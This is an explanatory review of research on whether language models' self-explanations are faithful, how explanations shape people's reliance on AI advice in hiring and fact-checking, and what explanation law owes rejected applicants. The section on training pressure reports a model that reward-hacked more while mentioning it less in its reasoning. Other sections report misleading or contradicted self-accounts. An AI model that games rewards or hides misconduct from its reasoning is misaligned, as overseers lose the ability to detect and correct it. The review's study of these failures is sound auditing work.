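Every model's accounts helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The related questions used real records rather than artificial edits, so the test avoided the strange inputs that weaken many others. These results are the best evidence that self-explanations carry information about a model's behaviour.

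However, much of that information does not depend on the model explaining its own decision. Mayne and colleagues replaced each account with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families tested, the other model's account provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the model's own. The remaining difference was statistically reliable in every family, and they interpret it as evidence of self-knowledge. But most of the benefit seems to come from stating a sensible rule for the case, which any competent model can do.

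The averages also include some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of accounts as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. A reader of that account would have expected it to stay on course again when the researchers swapped the sexes, but it swerved into the men.

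Gains varied with the subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading accounts more likely, but changing sex, race or age did not. These failures look more like difficulty in describing a complicated judgment than concealment of a prejudice. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary cases, but Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical.

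Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to their selected questions, where a user's opinion had changed the answer. The gains were −8% and −19%, so the accounts made the predictors worse. Accounts can evidently help with everyday decisions but mislead when something improper has influenced the decision, which is when an auditor most needs them.

### Supplying what the candidate lacked

When a model says it rejected a candidate because something was missing, a tester can add the missing thing and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using encyclopedia questions whose "candidates" were mostly films and people with short profiles, not job applicants. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film on the grounds that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death,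 the model switched to that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length had no effect, and neither did adding either sentence to a third option that the model had not mentioned.

That example was unusually clear. Across three models and about 380 questions, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the edited candidate in 25 cases where adding the unrelated sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The odds ratio of 3.57 is statistically significant, but the net difference is under five percentage points. Three other models showed no significant effect. The main planned comparison, which added the same sentences to the option nobody had mentioned, was also not significant (p = 0.24).

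In the strongest result, from a version with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected rival than when he added it to the unmentioned option (36 cases versus 9). The rejected rival is usually the runner-up, so almost any change to its profile may change the decision. Anyone who tests a stated reason by adding a qualification to a resume therefore needs to add an irrelevant line to another copy and compare the results. Otherwise, they may credit the reason with an effect that any edit would have had.

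### Reasons that the resume contradicts

A reviewer can expose some false accounts without an experiment, by checking them against the text. In Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific complaints were that the profile lacked something it actually contained. Finding such an error does not reveal what caused the decision.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) looked for similar errors in hiring. It tested four open models on 210 invented resumes for 14 jobs and concluded that the models' decisions and justifications often diverge. Its direct count is only weak evidence of this in normal use, because it comes from attempts to override the screening rules. In the 2,098 comparisons where the decision stayed the same despite such an attempt, only 8 justifications (0.4%) developed a new problem.

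The same audit found more troubling results in ordinary screening. Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications from each resume and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. A recruiter who relied on MiniMax's list would often have believed that an applicant had qualifications the resume no longer supported.

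Even when a model lowered its scores after the removals, its shortlisting decisions did not always change. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave lower scores for all 14 jobs, but shortlisted candidates less often for only two. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version every time. The scores and shortlisting decisions came from separate requests, so an employer cannot assume that an assessment from one request explains a decision from another. Roy and colleagues note that they tested whether the outputs were consistent, not whether the reasons matched the model's internal computation.

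### Asking the model for scores

A user can ask a model to score the importance of its inputs instead of explaining its decision in sentences. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) examined such scores on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, for example whether a listing for a Nikon D850 matches one for a Nikon D750. Three models scored the importance of each field or word and proposed changes that would reverse their answer. The study used ten datasets and three styles of prompt, and compared the models' explanations with those from methods that alter the records and query the model again, one of them based on LIME.

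The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and they fitted poorly with the evidence from changes to the records. The computed explanations were significantly more trustworthy, although they had some advantage because both they and the test of faithfulness work by removing parts of the input. There is another reason to doubt the self-explanations. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, different models described largely inconsistent procedures.

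Computed explanations took too much computation for routine use with large models, so Teofili and colleagues combined them with self-explanations. Their system, Ellmer, collects the features that a model names as important under the three prompts and uses them to decide which changes to test first. Its explanations were comparable in quality to those of the computed methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation. Self-explanations can therefore be useful even if they are often wrong, provided that another method checks them.

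A user can also check an explanation using only the model itself. If the explanation cites particular words as the reason for the answer, the user can remove them and ask again in a new conversation to see whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Free-form reasons are harder to check because they may not cite anything that a user can remove. As with word scores, different measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that two measures could disagree substantially about which written explanations were best.

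### Do different groups get different reasons?

A model might make the same decision about two applicants but give one careful reasons and the other a curt dismissal. Veldanda tested for this by changing only the detail that signalled a person's group, usually a name, in each of the 80 scenarios. The two justifications in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average (median 13.5). These differences were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed reasons, had no significant effect on length, tone or other features of style.

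Veldanda reports a statistically significant disparity on every measure, but the main test was almost certain to find one. It checked only whether the differences were larger than zero, ignoring which person received the longer text, and changing any name will alter the wording a little. As with the name-swap audits, comparing pairs of names from the same group would show how much of the difference is related to race, sex or religion. Without that comparison, the study is better evidence that justifications vary with irrelevant details than that they systematically favour one group.

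### When training changes what the model writes

If a model's written reasoning reveals bad behaviour, a developer may be tempted to train the model to leave that behaviour out of its reasoning. Google studied how direct pressure on a model's written reasoning during a training run affected reward hacking, which means scoring well in training through a trick instead of doing the task.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports figures from a training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100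 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking in the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The direction of the effect still matters to anyone who buys or audits a model, because reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on what its reasoning contained. Auditors should ask developers whether they did this, because the text alone will not reveal it.

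### Which uses the evidence supports

A self-explanation is most useful as a source of things to test. If the screener writes that club captaincy is not enough leadership experience, a reviewer can add more leadership experience to one copy of the resume and an irrelevant line to another, then compare the decisions. If it mentions the applicant's sex, the reviewer should investigate at once, but sex may not have affected the decision, so she still needs to change only the applicant's sex and see whether the result changes. Self-explanations can also give a rough idea of how a model will treat similar, uncontroversial cases, and they make it easier to spot claims that the resume contradicts.

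The evidence does not support ruling out a factor's influence because the model's account omits it. Reading more accounts helps only if the model sometimes mentions the factor. If it mentioned gender in a quarter of the decisions that gender had swayed, a reviewer who read eleven accounts of such decisions would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one mention. In the nursing example, the model never mentioned gender, so the reviewer could have read all the accounts from both versions without learning that it had decided most of the outcomes. An employer also should not tell a rejected applicant that she was denied an interview for the reason the model stated unless someone has changed that part of the application and seen the decision change.

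## Do explanations help people trust a model when they should?

A recruiter with two hundred applications cannot edit and resubmit each one to test the model's stated reason. She has to decide whether to follow each recommendation, and explanations are supposed to help her follow the correct ones and overrule the rest. In the experiments on finding faults before deployment, people judged whole models rather than single recommendations. They chose between two classifiers with LIME's help, or rated whether a model was fit to release.

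### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its advice. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) points out that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable, although time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice. For example, a recruiter in a hurry may follow a tool she distrusts. Afroogh and colleagues add that people can rely on a system solely because it performs consistently, without understanding how it works.

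The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Suppose a screener makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them correct, and a reviewer can accept or reverse each one.

| Reviewer | Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
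|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Selective | 70 | 5 | 70 + 15 = 85 |
| Selective, but more accepting | 75 | 10 | 75 + 10 = 85 |

The selective reviewer overrides ten correct recommendations and fifteen wrong ones, so she makes five more correct decisions than the screener. Suppose explanations make her more accepting, as in the last row. She makes as many correct decisions as before, but she follows twice as many wrong recommendations. An employer who measured only her accuracy would see no change. One who measured only her agreement with the screener would see it rise from 75% to 85% and might conclude that the explanations had helped.

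### Word highlights raise acceptance of good and bad advice

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and people with AI help 74.6%, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would have improved their results.

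Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either words highlighted by LIME (for the reviews) or a short argument written by a person (for the logic questions).

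On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. Adding highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong.

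The book reviews were an exception, where highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task unaided and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which makes this easier to learn, but recruiters seldom get that feedback about the applicants they reject.

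When one of the researchers picked out the key phrases by hand, 70% of participants on the beer task found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But participants who saw the hand-picked phrases were not significantly more accurate than those who saw highlights from LIME. A vendor's survey showing that users find its explanations useful is therefore poor evidence that the explanations lead to better decisions.

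### Highlights that arouse suspicion

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether seeing a gendered word highlighted helps people overrule biased AI advice. In their study, 600 lay people read 14 short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, eight of which were correct. The other six followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

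One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the third saw highlights from a model that used words predictive of gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The researchers chose simple models so that the highlights would be faithful.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants who saw gendered highlights rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for job-related highlights. They also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but these overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences were not significant.

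The highlights did shift mistakes from one group to another. Without them, participants mislabelled professors as teachers more often when the professor was a woman, by 19.3 points. Gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points because participants labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, regardless of their actual occupations.

The job-related highlights are more worrying. The recommendations and their stereotyped mistakes were the same as with the gendered highlights, yet people considered the model fairer and overrode it less. The gap between men and women was also wider than with no explanation. A reviewer who looks for gendered words and finds none may become less careful when a proxy for gender is causing the mistakes.

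### Written reasons and links

Language models normally give a few sentences of reasons for an answer, and people easily mistake these for an account of the model's real reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its responses as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025).

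Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

| Response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Minutes per question when wrong |
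|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so when Theta gave no explanation or links, people followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The overall level of overreliance is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, and the comparison between rows is more informative. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, though people spent half a minute longer on each wrong answer.

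Whether to show links alone or links with an explanation depends on how accurate the model is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If people behaved as in the table and all mistakes were equally harmful, links alone would produce more correct decisions when the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with an explanation would produce more above that. If following a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, links alone are better until the model is right about 87% of the time. A hospital and a quiz website could therefore reasonably choose different displays for the same model.

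The benefit of links also depends on people opening them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open links. The links were also real and relevant, and Oumi's test of Google's summaries showed that readers of AI search summaries cannot assume this.

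### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants checked eight claims with an AI that gave the correct verdict on half of them. The researchers made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. A control group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

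Warren and colleagues' participants used the evidence much more than Kim's had. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude from this that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can inspect the evidence.

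That conclusion may be too hopeful. People who saw reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, against 35.5% in the control group. In Kim's experiment, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by only slightly more, 4.6 points, so this study may have been too small to detect a four-point difference. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment could not measure how much the documents helped. Unlike a journalist or recruiter, participants could also choose "Do more research" without having to do it.

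The explanations clearly reduced checking. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with written reasons. A good summary can save time, but it can also lead a reader to skip the document that would have exposed a mistake.

### Biased advice in hiring

Resume screening gives reviewers fewer ways to notice bad advice than fact-checking does. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the applicants' work histories for quality and used names and memberships to signal race. Recommendations from a simulated AI showed no racial preference, a moderate one or an extreme one.

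Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so participants were not just acting on prejudices they already had. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were influenced in some conditions, so distrust did not reliably protect them. HR Dive reports that when the advice was extremely biased, people's choices were only slightly less biased than the advice.

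The experiment did not compare different explanations, but its design shows why explaining each recommendation separately is unlikely to reveal discrimination. When candidates are equally qualified, there is a sensible reason to choose any of them. A recruiter could confirm that each recommended applicant has the stated experience and agree every time, even if the pattern across many applications was discriminatory. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that requiring a person to take part in high-stakes decisions is not enough to address AI's influence on hiring decisions.

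Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations through reaction times, before screening the resumes. This made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Like the gendered highlights, taking the test shifted choices in one direction, but it did not teach people to recognise which recommendations were biased.

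### When an explanation is worth checking

An explanation can help a reader judge a particular recommendation when it exposes something she can check with less effort than doing the task herself. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Even a reader who knows no geography can see that this is roughly half, which contradicts the answer.

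Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still followed those answers 69.7% of the time, even though the explanations refuted them, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred naturally, on different questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

The explanation about Brazil was useful, although nothing shows that it was faithful to the model. The highlights in Schoeffer's experiment were faithful, but they did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Knowing that "research" counted towards "professor" does not establish whether this person is a professor. Explanations by example have the same limitation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants guessing someone's occupation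 saw two similar biographies from the AI's training data, with those people's real occupations. These gave participants a clue to the person's occupation but could not establish it.

In resume screening, the most useful reasons are claims about the document. If the screener writes "no nursing licence", a recruiter can check the resume for one in seconds. Such checks catch real mistakes, like the false complaints in Rastogi's experiment. "Not enough leadership experience" is harder to check, because the recruiter has to weigh the applicant's whole career, which is the task she hoped to avoid. Even if the licence is missing, the model may have rejected the applicant for another reason, such as the word "women's" in the resume.

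The effort has to be worth it as well. For a reviewer who wants to minimise her total losses, a check is worthwhile if

cost of the check < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake

Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, each mistake adds an hour of later work, and looking up the licence would reveal three-quarters of the mistakes. Looking it up would then save up to 0.20 × 0.75 × 60 = 9 minutes on average, far more than the check takes. Reviewing the application from scratch would not be worthwhile, because it would take 15 minutes and save only 12 on average, even if it revealed every mistake.

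This reasoning fits some of the evidence. People spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review, so highlights could save them little effort. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that found explanations more valuable on difficult tasks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise write that people weigh effort against benefit and are therefore less likely to accept wrong advice about an email to their boss than about the sentiment of a tweet.

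In hiring, however, a mistake mostly harms people other than the person who does the checking. A wrongly rejected applicant misses out on a job, and the recruiter may never find out. If the employer also sets her a quota of applications per hour, she has a strong reason to accept the explanation without reading it.

### Showing the other side, or deciding first

One response to overreliance is to use contrastive explanations, which also show people the case for the rival answer. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting words for both labels. In a pilot, this reduced overreliance but helped less when the AI was right. They then designed an adaptive version that explained both labels only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%.

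The adaptive version made people agree less often with uncertain advice, as intended, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of the three tasks. This may be because most of the uncertain advice was correct. For each set of reviews, 25 of the 50 recommendations fell below the threshold, and 18 of those 25 were correct. People who became more sceptical of all 25 would reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so to improve their accuracy they had to work out which seven were wrong.

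Other results are more encouraging. Wilson and colleagues cite work suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance, including Lee and Chew's 2023 study of counterfactual explanations for clinical decisions. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who reported that contrastive explanations that anticipate likely misconceptions can improve people's own decision-making skills. Improving those skills may matter more than improving agreement with the model, because people need some ability of their own to recognise bad advice.

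Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with a positive influence. They list highlighted features, similar examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Each entry rests on only a few experiments, and the review reports the direction of each effect but not its size, so an employer cannot tell from it how many mistakes they would prevent by asking people to decide first.

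The drawback is easier to predict, because a recruiter who must judge every application before seeing the recommendation saves no time on that judgement, and employers usually buy screeners to save time. An employer could reduce the lost time by asking for a first decision on only a random sample of applications. Wilson's participants chose evenly between groups when they had no advice, so their first decisions would have given the employer an unbiased baseline for judging the later ones.

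A more radical proposal, called evaluative AI, is to show people the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Warren and colleagues describe it as a way to make people reach their own conclusions, but they did not test it. It would remove the recommendation, which people tend to copy, but a model that selects the evidence could still influence the decision by leaving some out.

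### Why the results are hard to compare

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the 22 studies they reviewed compared only the advice with the final decision. Ten others also used the person's first decision, to see whether the advice had changed it. The remaining two classified reliance by whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

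Two measures of overreliance can give very different figures for the same data. Imagine 100 cases in which the AI is wrong. In 60 of them, the reviewer has already made the same mistake and keeps her answer. In the other 40, her first answer is correct, but she switches to the AI's wrong answer in 10. The simpler measure counts all 70 wrong decisions as overreliance, a rate of 70%. The measure that uses first decisions leaves out the 60 cases in which she was already wrong, so the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The 70% rate matters to applicants because it shows how many of the AI's mistakes get past the reviewer. Someone designing the display would be more interested in the AI's influence on her, which the 25% rate measures.

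The more informative measure requires researchers to ask participants for a first decision before showing them the recommendation, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Asking for that decision is a form of cognitive forcing, so people who see the recommendation straight away may rely on it more than these participants did. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, and seven used simulated AI, so their results may not carry over to experienced recruiters using a real screener.

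Questionnaires about trust cannot show whether people rely on a model when they should. In Warren's experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to use its verdicts (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the evidence (−0.29). Differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people used the verdicts. The paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and use of the verdicts within each of its three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive one overall and may be an error. Even a reliable correlation between trust and use would not show whether people follow the right advice. An employer can find that out only by giving recruiters applications for which the correct decision is known, including some with wrong recommendations, and counting how often they follow wrong recommendations and reject correct ones.

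## What explanation is owed to a person after an automated decision?

When a recruiter follows a model's wrong recommendation, the applicant is harmed. She wants to know why that one decision went against her and what would have changed it. A court or regulator wants to know whether the decision broke the law. A developer, by contrast, looks for faults across thousands of possible inputs before release, and controls the model and can repair them. The applicant, court and regulator don't control the model, so they depend on an explanation from a company that may lose money if the explanation is damaging.

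### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case on this phrase, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her the information she was due. The court enforcing this finding then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the agency had to do in practice.

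The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22. The credit agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

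The word "actually" amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, since a plausible account of a procedure the agency did not use would not satisfy it. The keywords at the head of the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) include "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided", but the press release describes no test that an explanation must pass. The suggestion about different data is the easiest part to verify, because it asks for the result of a counterfactual edit, which anyone with access to the model can repeat.

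The right has a gap in hiring. It depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer can answer that a recruiter made the final choice. An earlier CJEU ruling, SCHUFA, narrows the gap. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. An applicant could argue by analogy that a vendor's score counts too if recruiters nearly always follow it. Experiments in which people copied biased recommendations up to 90% of the time would support that argument, but SCHUFA concerned credit, and it is less certain that the ruling applies to a recruiter using their own employer's software.

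### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations". Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that these must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. So a rejected job applicant would ask the employer, whereas in the Austrian case the company that computed the score had to explain it. The employer depends on the vendor's instructions for use, which may not contain enough to explain an individual rejection.

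The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include AI used in employment, according to the National Law Review, and Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives CV analysis as an example. A resume screener is therefore the kind of system Article 86 was written for. "Clear and meaningful" implies the explanation should be true, but the phrase is weaker than the CJEU's "actually applied" and comes with no standard for measuring faithfulness.

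It is hard to say when the right takes effect. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation's official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), neither amends Article 86 nor gives it a separate date. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. On this reading, employers have owed these explanations since 2 August 2026.

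Article 111(2), another amended provision, also supports the later date. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly after that. Every screener in use in December 2026 was on the market before the rules take effect in December 2027. If the provision means what it appears to mean, no private employer yet owes an Article 86 explanation for a screener's decision, and an employer that keeps an old screener without significantly redesigning it may never owe one. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A court could read the two provisions differently, but an applicant rejected today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

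### American rules on credit and hiring

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the borrower an adverse-action notice listing its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues write that both the regulation's text and the purposes of the legislation behind it require these reasons to reflect the basis of the model's decision accurately. This is a clear legal demand for faithfulness, but it does not specify how to measure faithfulness, and different methods can select different reasons for the same refusal. One American bank has proposed ranking possible notices by the average contribution of their reasons, using a version of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues find that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved.

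The duty falls on creditors, so a job applicant rejected by a resume screener cannot use it. New York City's Local Law 144 does cover hiring tools. It requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit that compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Employers do not have to tell a rejected candidate why she was rejected, so the law does not address whether those reasons are faithful. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

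Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any American state. The provision helps applicants, but they still have to prove discrimination, and it does not itself give them an explanation of the decision to use as evidence.

### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco, shows how hard that proof can be. Workday sells recruiting software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that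 his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday denies this.

The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She let the case proceed on disparate impact, the theory that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

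On 22 June 2026 she mostly refused Workday's request to dismiss recent additions to the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe four decisions:

- Claims under California's employment discrimination law could proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable.
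- One plaintiff could pursue a disability claim based on proxies, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery.
- Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.
- She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, for the same reason.

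Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if true, this does not answer the proxy claim, because qualifications such as a degree or an unbroken work history can carry information about a protected trait.

The June order decided which claims may go forward but did not decide whether the tools discriminated. Lin has since refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, Law360 reported on its page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* on 6 July. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined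 the age claim, leaving them to sue individually. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### Which evidence would prove discrimination?

Disparate impact is a claim about groups, so outcome statistics are the most direct evidence. When Lin provisionally approved the age group in May 2025, she wrote that plaintiffs can prove the net effect of a unified policy "through statistical evidence", even if the effect varies between employers (reported by Mealey's in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*).

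One person's rejections are much weaker evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had a 7.6% chance of an offer, fewer than one applicant in a thousand would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance were 2%, 13% of applicants would be. A long run of rejections could therefore reflect discrimination, a difficult job market or a poor match between the applicant and the jobs.

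A comparison between employers would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers with an AI feature switched off advance 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones, while employers with it switched on advance 20% and 12%. Then

added gap = (20 − 12) − (20 − 18) = 6 percentage points

With the feature on, older applicants advance at 60% of the younger group's rate, below the four-fifths threshold. If the two sets of employers are otherwise similar, the feature is the likely cause.

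Workday makes a cruder version of this comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the plaintiffs describe being rejected or hearing nothing both at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at almost 500 that had not. But rejection is the usual result at any employer, so the comparison reveals little about whether older applicants fared worse with the feature on.

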